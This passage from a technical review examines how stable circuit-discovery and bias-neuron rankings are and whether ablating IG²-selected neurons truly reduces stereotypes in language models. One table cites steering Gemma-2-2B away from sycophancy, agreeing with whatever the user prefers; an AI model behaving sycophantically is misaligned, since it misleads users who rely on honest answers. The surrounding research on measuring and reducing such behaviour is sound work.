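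Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. But the gap between the columns is suspicious, because the average over a bootstrap dataset should vary about as much as the average over a new dataset of the same size. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with new prompts. Redrawing the same prompts shouldn't quadruple the error, so the two experiments probably differ in something else, such as the number or type of prompts. The low bootstrap figures are a good reason to test a circuit for stability, but they are weak evidence that sampling matters more than wording.

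Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only the one-edge circuit meets this standard. Two lists of 500 neurons with an index of 0.8 share about 444 neurons. The standard doesn't suit very short lists, because two lists of three neurons can only have an index of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

### Changing the method on the same data

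Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and compared seven variants of the method in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the median circuit of the seven as a reference. On the year task, the reference is a 28-edge circuit from EAP-IG with scores summed over prompts and average activations as replacements. Changing the sum to a median and the averages to activations from a counterfactual prompt gives a 10-edge circuit that shares only 3 edges with the reference, for a Jaccard index of 3/35, or 0.086.

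Because two settings change at once, this number doesn't show which one matters. Another variant changes only the replacement activations. It has 16 edges, and its index of 0.571 is 16/28, so all its edges are in the reference. The 10-edge circuit has only 3 edges in the reference and therefore shares at most 3 with the 16-edge one. These two circuits differ only in using a median instead of a sum, but their index is at most 3/23, or 0.13. Switching between a sum and a median is therefore enough to replace most of the circuit.

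On the name task, replacing only the sum over prompts with a median leaves 2 of 11 edges shared. The lowest overlap is 1 edge out of 14 (0.071), between the median version of EAP-IG and a variant that sums over prompts and averages the gradients at just the two ends of the path.

A median can change a ranking this much because it ignores effects that occur on fewer than half of the prompts. A neuron that scores 0.10 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.04 and a median of 0. This matters for bias neurons because a stereotype may affect only some of the adjectives or occupations in a dataset.

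The method matters much less in other cases. On verb agreement in the same Llama model, the sum and the median give an index of 0.84, and on the name task in GPT-2 small they produce the same 20-edge circuit. In Llama, the name-task circuits from all the variants give a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the variants may disagree partly because none of them captured the mechanism.

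In experiments on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also replaced the counterfactual prompt with random noise added to the word embeddings, and varied the noise level from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise level, and the overlap between them was most variable at a level of about 0.2. A researcher who uses a noisy baseline for bias neurons would therefore need to try several noise levels as well as several seeds.

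When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the year task in GPT-2 small, a small core of edges recurred across the resulting circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of circuits, and the most frequent one appeared in 91.5%. The average Jaccard index doesn't show this core because it gives core and borderline edges the same weight.

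### CEAP and the weighting of gradients

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes part of the instability to how EAP-IG weights gradients. It proposes CEAP, which scores edges by conductance, weighting each gradient in proportion to the change in activation at that step.

They illustrate the difference with two units whose contributions to the output add up. The first unit's activation rises by 1/3 in the first third of the path, by 1 in the second and by 1/3 in the last. The output's gradient with respect to this unit is 1 in the first and last thirds and 0 in the second, so the unit contributes 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The second unit's activation rises steadily by 3 with a gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1, and EAP-IG also scores it 1. EAP-IG therefore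 wrongly ranks the first unit above the second. CEAP gives the correct scores of 0.67 and 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks units correctly when their contributions add up in this way. They describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP, which is a little misleading because the error is the same every time for the same prompt. The error can still make circuits less stable if it differs between prompts. The proof doesn't cover units that interact. As we saw earlier, conductance can give a large score to a neuron whose activation is the same at both ends of the path.

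The CEAP paper tested the method on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, it compared the circuits found from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, treating each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. CEAP is a useful improvement for input paths, but single-neuron paths don't have the weighting problem it addresses, because their scores depend only on the two endpoints.

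### Different wordings and names

Circuits still differ between templates under CEAP. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can test every wording.

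In one case, a circuit from one prompt reversed the model's verb preference on another. The circuit came from "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the model should continue with a plural verb. Wu and colleagues applied it to "The teachers the parent", which they also count as requiring a plural verb. On this second prompt, the full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones. With the first prompt's circuit, singular verbs got 0.22 more probability than plural ones. The two prompts' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.13.

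Differences in method and prompts may explain why these results seem to contradict the average overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, and they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. The templates of Wu and colleagues also differ in grammatical structure, so the model may need different steps to find the subject. Prompts about bias are usually more alike, which may be why the lists from different templates in BERT and RoBERTa shared a third to three quarters of their neurons.

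Even a change that leaves the template intact can alter a circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied single-gradient edge attribution patching to GPT-2 and changed only the names in the recipient task, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The circuits differed, and their overlap fell as they kept more edges. The method has no random element, so the names alone caused the difference.

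The names are irrelevant to the recipient task but may matter for bias. If a researcher replaces "Emily" with another name that suggests a woman of similar age and background, the list of bias neurons should stay about the same. If it doesn't, some of the neurons probably respond to particular names.

### Different lists with similar effects

Lists with different members can perform the same function. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits from 20 random starting points, and nearly all the circuits solved the recipient task perfectly. Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which is 0.30% of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one. However, requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is very strict. Twenty random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would contain about 15,000 different edges. The searches therefore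 favoured certain edges, but many combinations of edges were good enough.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the effect of a selected set can be stable even when its members change. The method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's running vector into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. It selects pairs of features in different layers that are active together more often on prompts with a target behaviour, such as toxic text, than on contrasting prompts. It then averages the directions of the selected features in each layer to get a steering vector, and adds a multiple of that vector to the running vector to change the behaviour.

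They repeated the selection with two random draws of prompts in Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the selected edges | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Cosine similarity of the steering vectors | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user prefers), well over a third of the edges in the combined set were not shared. The steering vectors still pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

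The same can happen with neurons because a layer adds up their contributions. Suppose four neurons have an activation of 1 and write the vectors (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The first two and the last two both add up to (2, 0), so two lists with no neurons in common can contribute the same vector. If a layer contains many such near-duplicates, resampling could change a list of bias neurons without changing its effect on the demographic gap. The list could still be useful for reducing bias, but it would be wrong to claim that these particular neurons carry the stereotype.

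Two draws are a small sample, and the effect was less stable in another experiment by Saadatinia and colleagues. When they kept the sycophancy prompts and drew new contrasting prompts of the same kind, the reduction fell from 0.070 to 0.014. With unrelated Wikipedia text as the contrast, it fell to zero. Researchers should therefore measure how stable the effect is, as well as how stable the list is.

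### How to test a list of bias neurons

No published study appears to have bootstrapped the prompts used to compute an IG² ranking. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) compares the top circuit edges across grammatical structures and between gender and demographic bias, which tests the effect of wording and subject matter, not sampling noise.

The test would need no extra model runs. The researcher saves the score $S_{ip}$ of each neuron $i$ on each prompt $p$ when first calculating the ranking. For BERT-base and 1,700 prompts, this is about 63 million numbers, or 250 megabytes. Each bootstrap dataset $b$ then only requires a new average:

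$$\bar S_i^{(b)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} c_p^{(b)} S_{ip}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $c_p^{(b)}$ is how often prompt $p$ was drawn. After at least 100 draws, the researcher applies the full selection rule to each set of averages. A cut-off at a fifth of the highest score must move with the highest score in each draw, since this is one of the ways in which a list can change.

Related prompts should stay together when the data are resampled. The 1,700 prompts of Liu and colleagues combine 17 templates with 100 adjectives. If a researcher draws prompts individually, every template will appear about 100 times in each dataset, and the neuron lists will look stable even if they depend heavily on these 17 templates. Drawing templates and adjectives, each with all its prompts, tests whether the lists would stay similar with new templates and adjectives.

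Three results are worth reporting. The first is the rank correlation between pairs of rankings. Spearman's version for $N$ neurons without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s two ranks. Over a whole model, this tells us almost nothing about the top of the list. Reversing the order of the top 500 among Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 neurons would lower $\rho$ by only about three billionths. Researchers should therefore also calculate it for just the neurons that reach the top 500 in at least one of the two rankings.

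The second is the Jaccard index of the top $k$ neurons, for several values of $k$. If it is high for the top 50 and low for the top 500, the list is probably too long. The third is each neuron's selection frequency:

$$f_i = \frac{\text{number of draws in which neuron } i \text{ makes the list}}{\text{number of draws}}$$

A neuron with a frequency of 0.98 is a much safer choice for further study than one with 0.55, even if both are on the original list. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly resamples inputs, but to find how often a neuron receives the same description.

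A closer precedent is *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which examines neurons associated with false statements. It treats an average bootstrap Jaccard index below 0.7 as a warning sign. It also raises a concern if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have highly correlated partners outside the list. For bias neurons, this second check would help explain a low Jaccard index, because a method may choose between near-duplicates almost at random.

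The number of prompts probably matters a great deal. *RACE* (2026) scored neurons in Qwen3-4B on growing subsets of 378 coding problems and compared the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer with those selected using the full set. The Jaccard index was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300. These values are somewhat optimistic because each subset is part of the full set. Bias prompts may also need larger samples than coding problems. Gamboa and colleagues' list for disability, with only 184 prompts, would be a good one to test first.

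## Agreement with ablation: what happens when the ranked neurons are switched off

A list of neurons can stay the same across resampled prompts even if those neurons have little influence on the model's answers. Researchers test that influence by switching the neurons off and measuring the bias again. Published results range from no change to an 85% drop in bias, and several of the largest drops came with serious damage to the model.

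### Suppression and amplification in FairBERTa

Liu and colleagues got the 22.98% reduction in FairBERTa's female–male gap by setting the listed neurons to zero. When they doubled these neurons' activations instead, the gap on the same prompts increased by 29.05%. Doubling the activations of random neurons had very little effect.

The doubling result is more convincing than the zeroing result, because damage to the model could explain the effect of zeroing but poorly explains why the gap grows when the same neurons become more active. Doubling also takes the activations beyond the IG² path, which stops at the actual activation. The two effects are similar in size, as we would expect if the gap depended almost linearly on these neurons.

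Zeroing the ranked neurons in FairBERTa removed only 23% of the gap, so most of it comes from other parts of the model. That is still a large effect for so few neurons, since FairBERTa's lists contain only about ten on average.

### StereoSet

Liu and colleagues measured these changes on the same pairs of demographic words and types of adjective they had used to select the neurons, so they also tested the models on StereoSet. This benchmark has sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", each with a stereotyped completion ("soft"), an anti-stereotyped one ("determined") and an unrelated one ("fish").

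The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of sentences for which the model prefers the stereotyped completion to the anti-stereotyped one, and its ideal value is 50. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage for which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one, ideally 100. A third score, ICAT, combines them:

$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100 - \mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

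| Model | Neurons zeroed | SS | LMS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.93 | 87.29 | 75.19 |
| BERT | IG² | 52.78 | 86.64 | 81.82 |
| BERT | Union_IG | 51.01 | 31.47 | 30.83 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.46 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| RoBERTa | IG² | 57.43 | 91.39 | 77.81 |
| RoBERTa | Union_IG | 53.82 | 30.61 | 28.27 |
| FairBERTa | None | 58.62 | 91.90 | 76.06 |
| FairBERTa | IG² | 53.44 | 91.05 | 84.79 |
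| FairBERTa | Union_IG | 52.27 | 37.36 | 35.66 |

Zeroing the IG² neurons moved every model's stereotype score four to five points closer to 50 and lowered LMS by less than one point. In RoBERTa, it reduced the stereotype score slightly more than the retraining that produced FairBERTa did. This is good evidence that the lists identify neurons that contribute to bias, because the StereoSet sentences differ from the prompts that Liu and colleagues used to score the neurons.

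Switching off the neurons from Union_IG, which pools separate lists for the two groups' words, brought the stereotype score closest to 50 in all three models. But it also lowered the language modeling score (LMS) to between 31 and 37, when random choices would give at least 50. The models chose irrelevant words like "fish" more often than they would by guessing, so their balanced stereotype scores don't mean that they treat the groups fairly.

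### Two conflicting results on Llama-3.1-8B

Lin and colleagues compared their own methods with IG². In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the IG² neurons left the StereoSet stereotype score for gender unchanged at 77.34, which corresponds to 99 stereotyped choices on 128 sentences. The score for religion rose from 56.94 to 61.64, though this amounts to only four more stereotyped choices.

Gamboa and colleagues got a very different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. They zeroed 500 neurons and tested the model on BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes with two people. For example, the two people are at the doctor's office, and the question is which of them has a certain illness. The model can name either person or answer "unknown". When the scene doesn't contain the answer, "unknown" is correct, and the bias score is

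$$s = (1 - \mathrm{accuracy}) \left( 2\, \frac{n_{\mathrm{biased}}}{n_{\mathrm{named}}} - 1 \right)$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{named}}$ is the number of answers that name a person, and $n_{\mathrm{biased}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. The score fell from 0.47 to 0.07, averaged over five seeds. The model's accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell, from 53.5% to 43.2%.

Part of the explanation is the benchmark. Lin and colleagues tested the same Llama model in other ways and found that suppressing the IG² neurons did have some effect:

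| Test of Llama-3.1-8B | Measure | Original | IG² neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | Stereotyped choices | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| BBQ, gender | Correct "unknown" answers | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| BBQ, nationality | Correct "unknown" answers | 33.8% | 33.4% |
| BBQ, religion | Correct "unknown" answers | 60.7% | 68.3% |
| WinoBias | Stereotyped minus anti-stereotyped choices | 25.3 points | 14.6 points |
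| Bias-NLI | Correct "neutral" answers | 81.8% | 86.9% |

In WinoBias, the model fills in the missing pronoun in sentences about people in different occupations. In Bias-NLI, it judges, for instance, whether "The nurse ate a bagel" follows from "The woman ate a bagel". The correct answer is that the first sentence neither follows from the second nor contradicts it.

The difference between WinoBias and StereoSet makes sense because IG² is designed to find neurons that affect the choice between two demographic words, which is the kind of choice the model makes in WinoBias. In StereoSet's gender example, the sentence names the groups and the model chooses an adjective. There is no obvious reason to expect a neuron that promotes "she" over "he" to also promote "soft" over "determined".

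StereoSet may also be too coarse to detect moderate changes. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 gender-related neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the stereotyped completion on StereoSet fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant. On their own benchmark, the same intervention lowered the probability of stereotyped answers by more than 20 points.

But the benchmark can't explain the whole difference, because both teams used BBQ. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the share of wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell by about a tenth, from 45.5% to 41.0%. If the wrong answers fitted the stereotypes as often as before, the bias score would also fall by about a tenth, far less than 85%.

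How Gamboa and colleagues averaged the scores may have added to the drop. They used only the 150 stereotypes on which the original model was most biased and gave the strongest ones the most weight. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, and a disturbance that reshuffles the answers would tend to lower them even if it didn't reduce bias overall. This effect seems small when the disturbance is small. When they zeroed a comparison set of neurons, chosen by activation probability entropy to be active mainly on one kind of biased text, the score fell by only 1% in Gemma 3 and 5% in Olmo 3.

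Instruction tuning alone is not enough to produce a large effect either. Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 were also instruction-tuned, and zeroing their IG² neurons reduced the bias score by only 22% and 26%. Gamboa and colleagues also scored neurons differently. They attributed the signed gap on 4,289 sentences with known stereotypes, while the IG² formula that Lin and colleagues quote uses the absolute gap. A signed gap should be better at finding neurons that push towards the stereotype.

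The number of neurons probably matters most. If Lin and colleagues kept the original cut-off at a fifth of the highest score, they may have suppressed only a handful of neurons, not 500. The side effects fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues' accuracy on BBQ questions that the scene does answer fell by less than two points, while Gamboa and colleagues' model lost ten points on general knowledge. Running both benchmarks after zeroing the top 5, 50 and 500 neurons in both versions of Llama would settle the question.

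### Damage can look like fairness

A model that answers at random has no bias on most of these measures. Lin and colleagues make this point in connection with a theorem about their method. If $B$ is the measure of bias and $y$ the model's output, an intervention that changes the output by $\Delta y$ changes the bias by at most

$$|\Delta B| \le \lVert \nabla B \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta y \rVert$$

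with the gradient taken at some point between the old and the new output. A large reduction in bias therefore requires either a large change in the output or a measure that is very sensitive to it. The theorem doesn't say whether the change is harmful, but a model that has lost all ability would show very little bias.

A model that answered BBQ at random would be correct a third of the time, and half of its wrong answers would fit the stereotype, so its bias score would be (2/3) × (2 × 1/2 − 1) = 0. A model that always answered "A" would also score about zero if the order of the options was balanced. The Llama scores that Gamboa and colleagues report for Filipino and German, 0.00 and −0.01, could therefore come from a fair model or from one that answers at random or always picks the same letter.

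Llama still answered 43.2% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ablation removed a little over a third of its advantage over guessing, and some of the 85% drop in its bias score may come from this damage. The smaller effect in Olmo is more convincing evidence of debiasing, because the bias score fell by 26% while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer would help show how much of the reduction in Llama came from fairer answers.

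Lin and colleagues' results for two other models show the problem more clearly. They tested IG² on four categories of stereotypes in three models. The stereotype score changed by more than five points in only four of these 12 cases:

| Model and category | SS | LMS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, gender | 82.4 → 44.7 | 97.7 → 66.4 | 34.4 → 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B, nationality | 60.0 → 46.0 | 92.5 → 66.9 | 74.0 → 61.5 |
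| Mistral-7B, profession | 69.4 → 51.8 | 93.6 → 68.2 | 57.3 → 65.7 |
| Mistral-7B, religion | 60.8 → 51.8 | 93.7 → 70.9 | 73.4 → 68.4 |

The reported percentages are consistent with a scoring method in which the model picks one of the three completions. Under that method, random picks would give an LMS of 66.7 and a stereotype score of 50. Suppressing the neurons brought the model close to these values in all four cases.

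ICAT doesn't reliably show this. It rose by 25 points for gender in Llama-3.2-3B, to 59.38. Lin and colleagues' own method based on Forward-IG reached the same ICAT with an LMS of 97.66 and a stereotype score of 69.60. Random guessing would score higher, at 66.7. Researchers should therefore report the stereotype and language scores separately, as both teams do.

### Stereotypes and factual knowledge of gender

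Zeroing can also remove knowledge that the model should keep. Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark to test for this with both stereotype prompts ("nurse") and factual ones ("sister"). For prompts that call for a pronoun or a gender, they compared the probabilities of the expected word, the word for the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

The neurons were selected in Llama-3.1-8B on stereotype prompts, using a score that attributes the probability of the expected word rather than a gap. One test set the activations of the top 50 neurons to zero, and another set each to its average. The last column gives ratios of the average probabilities.

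| Prompts | Intervention | Expected | Opposite | Neutral | Expected ÷ opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | None | 67.66% | 28.90% | 3.43% | 2.3 |
| Stereotype | Zero ablation | 47.03% | 23.81% | 29.16% | 2.0 |
| Stereotype | Mean ablation | 61.52% | 31.16% | 7.33% | 2.0 |
| Factual | None | 91.49% | 7.17% | 1.33% | 12.8 |
| Factual | Zero ablation | 79.86% | 12.38% | 7.77% | 6.5 |
| Factual | Mean ablation | 88.20% | 9.69% | 2.11% | 9.1 |

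On stereotype prompts, zeroing the neurons only reduced the ratio of the stereotyped gender's probability to the opposite gender's from 2.3 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The expected word's probability fell by 20.6 points, which could be mistaken for successful debiasing, but the opposite word also lost probability, and nearly all of the lost probability went to the neutral word. On factual prompts, where favoring the expected gender is correct, the ratio fell by half.

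Switching off the ranked neurons mostly made the model less likely to mention gender and did little to balance the two genders. We would expect this from a score for a single word, because such a score ranks neurons that promote both groups' words highly. The change is not all bad, since a neutral word may well be the best answer after "nurse".

Zeroing the ranked neurons reduced the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine answers from 21.8 to 7.5 points on stereotype prompts and from 43.8 to 18.0 on factual ones. A researcher who measured only the stereotype gap would conclude that zeroing had removed two thirds of the bias, but the gap can also shrink because both words become less probable. Reporting the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities as well would show how much of the reduction came from that general drop.

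Mean ablation changed the ratio on stereotype prompts as much as zero ablation did and harmed factual knowledge less. The extra effect of zero ablation in Llama was therefore mainly a shift from gendered to neutral words. This result comes from only one model and one list, but it is a good reason to try mean ablation before zero ablation.

In Olmo-7B, mean ablation of the neurons selected for stereotypes still affected factual prompts more than stereotype prompts. The expected word's probability fell by 32.6 percentage points on factual prompts (from 90.1% to 57.5%) and by 13.9 points on stereotype prompts (from 63.7% to 49.8%).

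Some of the damage was grammatical. Veloso and Schütze examined the ten most likely next words for prompts that call for a pronoun, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". Ablating just five neurons in Olmo reduced the number of personal pronouns among these words from 308 to 130 and increased the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344.

Another test used DiFair, a set of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, some of which contain clues to a person's gender. Zeroing ten neurons in Llama reduced the gap between masculine and feminine words from 45.6 to 40.3 points in sentences with such clues, where a gap is appropriate. In neutral sentences, the gap fell from 6.5 to 5.8 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

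One possible remedy, zeroing only the neurons that appear on the stereotype list and on none of the factual ones, had little effect when tested. Veloso and Schütze tried a version of this with the top 50 neurons found only for stereotype-based gender prompts. The expected word's probability on stereotype prompts rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%, and no answers changed. The neurons behind the original effect were therefore mostly shared by stereotypes and facts.

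### Does the order within the list matter?

Nearly all these experiments zero a whole list, so they say little about whether the first neuron matters more than the last. Veloso and Schütze tested lists of two lengths, which allows a rough check. Zeroing the top ten neurons in Llama lowered the expected word's probability on stereotype prompts by 4.07 points, and zeroing all 50 lowered it by 20.64. We can divide the changes by the number of neurons:

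| Neurons | Drop per neuron, stereotype prompts | Drop per neuron, factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–10 | 0.41 points | 0.14 points |
| Ranks 11–50, added to the top ten | 0.41 points | 0.26 points |

On stereotype prompts, the top ten neurons had no larger effect per neuron than the other group, so the scores did not predict the size of the effect. Mean ablation produces the same pattern, with 0.12 points per neuron in both groups.

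The ranking did contain some information, because a shorter list was more selective. Zeroing the top ten neurons affected stereotypes about three times as much as facts, compared with 1.6 times for the next 40. The equal effects on stereotypes could also result from interactions, for instance if lower-ranked neurons partly compensated for the loss of the top ten until they too were zeroed. Zeroing ranks 11–20 alone and comparing the effect with that of zeroing ranks 1–10 would distinguish between the two explanations.

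### Why some agreement is guaranteed

A single-neuron score is already an ablation effect, so repeating that ablation on the same prompts checks only the program's arithmetic. This holds for any baseline, as long as the ablation replaces the neuron's activation with that baseline value.

The ablation test is informative when it differs from the scoring in some way. Doubling the activations, as Liu and colleagues did, tests values outside the range covered by the integration path. Testing on new prompts shows whether the neurons matter beyond the sentences used to select them, which is important because the highest scores on any one set of prompts are partly due to chance. Replacing activations with values from counterfactual prompts tests whether the effect depends on switching the neuron off completely.

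Zeroing several neurons together is also a real test, because separate effects need not add up when neurons can replace each other. The absolute gap causes a different problem, even if the neurons don't interact at all. Suppose the probability of "female" is 0.12 higher than that of "male", and three neurons each add 0.08 to this difference:

| Neurons zeroed | P(female) − P(male) | Absolute gap |
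|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Two | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Three | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Each of the three neurons has an IG² score of 0.08, because zeroing it alone reduces the absolute gap from 0.12 to 0.04. The ranking correctly predicts these individual effects, but zeroing all three neurons together leaves the absolute gap at 0.12, with "male" now ahead. A researcher can detect this overshooting by reporting the signed gap and by adding neurons to the ablation one at a time.

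Backup components can also hide a neuron's role by restoring most of the gap after the neuron is ablated. Measuring the neuron's direct effect on the logits, before later layers can respond, would help detect this, but it would miss the neuron's ordinary effects through those layers.

### Patching and zero ablation can disagree

The choice of replacement value can also change which method looks best. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs several tests on the same circuit. Two of them keep the selected components unchanged and disturb everything else. The patching test gives the other components their activations from a counterfactual prompt, and the ablation test sets them to zero or an average. Both calculate

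$$F = \frac{y_{\mathrm{circuit}} - y_{\mathrm{corrupt}}}{y_{\mathrm{clean}} - y_{\mathrm{corrupt}}}$$

where $y_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $y_{\mathrm{corrupt}}$ are the full model's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and $y_{\mathrm{circuit}}$ is the output with everything outside the circuit disturbed. A score of 1 means that the selected components fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

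They tested circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives an object:

| Method | Patching test | Zero-ablation test |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, single gradient | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG, straight input path | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP, input path that adapts to the model | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| CD-T, no gradients | 0.894 | 1.000 |

Under patching, the three gradient methods are equally good and CD-T is slightly worse. Under zero ablation, CD-T is best and EAP-GP keeps only about a fifth of the behaviour. A likely reason is that zeroing everything outside the selected components also removes general grammatical processing, which is the same for both prompts. A method based on the difference between those prompts is unlikely to select the components that do this processing.

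A perfect score also doesn't mean that a circuit is the only one that works. Earlier research identified 15 attention heads that matter for this task. None of them are among the top 15 components from CD-T, 12 of which are feed-forward blocks. The three EAP methods each include nine or ten of the 15 heads.

These results are for large components, so they may not carry over to neurons. The tests also check whether the selected components are sufficient when the rest of the model is disturbed, whereas the usual test for bias neurons, zeroing them, checks whether they are necessary when the rest works normally. If either of two neurons can produce the gap alone, each is sufficient, but zeroing only one of them won't remove the gap.

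Replacement values also affect bias scores. Lin and colleagues tried several constants for the units at the projection layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the top 40% of these units to zero gave a gender stereotype score of 71.4 and an LMS of 98.4. Changing only the replacement value, to −2, lowered these scores to 46.2 and 71.1.

### Better random controls

Zeroing an equal number of random neurons is a useful minimum comparison, but it is easy to beat because most neurons in a model have almost no effect on a given prompt. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 random neurons in Llama, the expected word's probability on stereotype prompts changed from 67.66% to 67.68%. Almost any method that finds active neurons near the output would produce a larger effect.

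Gamboa and colleagues report no random control for their list of 500 neurons. Their comparison with activation probability entropy partly makes up for this, because that method selected an average of 747 neurons for each kind of bias in Llama and reduced the score by only 20%. The number of neurons alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of IG². But most of the IG² neurons are in the last two layers, so a fairer control would draw 500 neurons with similar activations from those layers.

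Lin and colleagues tested their own projection-layer method more thoroughly. For each StereoSet category, they drew 50 random sets of units and treated them the same way as the units chosen by Forward-IG. The chosen units brought the stereotype score closer to 50 than the random sets did in all four categories, with a slightly lower LMS for profession. This is good evidence that Forward-IG selects units better than chance, but the experiment didn't cover IG² neurons in the feed-forward layers.

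On WinoBias, random units had a surprisingly large effect in one model. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices was as follows:

| Model | Original | Random units | Units chosen by Forward-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4 | 53.6 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 33.3 | 17.9 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, random selection accounts for about half of the 73-point reduction in bias, although Lin and colleagues write that it does not reduce bias at all. The intervention changes a large share of the layer, so even a random choice can disturb the output considerably. Without this random control, the whole reduction would seem to come from choosing the right units.

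CircuitKIT compares a circuit with random ones by calculating how many standard deviations separate them. For a list of bias neurons, the corresponding measure is

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{list}} - \bar\Delta_{\mathrm{random}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the reduction in bias, and the average and standard deviation come from the random draws. Seth and colleagues also compare circuits with components chosen for their large weights, which is a harder test than random selection. For bias neurons, the hardest test would use neurons that damage general language ability as much as the listed ones do. If they reduced the gap equally, the listed neurons would have no special connection to bias.

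### Comparing scores with exact effects

The most direct test of a ranking is to ablate neurons one at a time and correlate the effects with the scores. No published study appears to report this correlation for IG². Kramár and colleagues made such comparisons only for single-gradient scores, and Hanna and colleagues only for edges between components.

One comparison by Lin and colleagues suggests that the size of a score can be a poor guide to how much intervening in a layer will reduce bias. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average Backward-IG score for nationality was about 92 times as large at the projection layer as in the first layer. Yet intervening at the projection layer lowered the stereotype score from 66.3 to 62.9, while intervening in the first layer lowered it to 57.4, with almost the same LMS. The projection layer did better in most of their other comparisons. They also replaced activations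 with constants that need not be zero, so the effects they measured are not exactly what the scores estimate.

Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared eight ways of ranking neurons for factual answers. They zeroed the top ten neurons from each method in GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, on 1,350 and 3,141 sentences. Their own score did best. For a neuron that adds the vector $mv$ to the running vector $x$, it is the increase in the log probability of the answer $w$:

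$$\mathrm{Imp} = \log p(w \mid x + mv) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

They left out integrated gradients because of the computation it takes, and they tested each top ten as a group, so the experiment doesn't test the order of the neurons within it. But their score would be a useful comparison for IG². Subtracting the score for "male" from the score for "female" gives each neuron's direct contribution to the logit gap from a single forward pass. If zeroing the neurons with the largest contributions reduced bias as much as zeroing the IG² neurons, the 20 steps of integration would add little.

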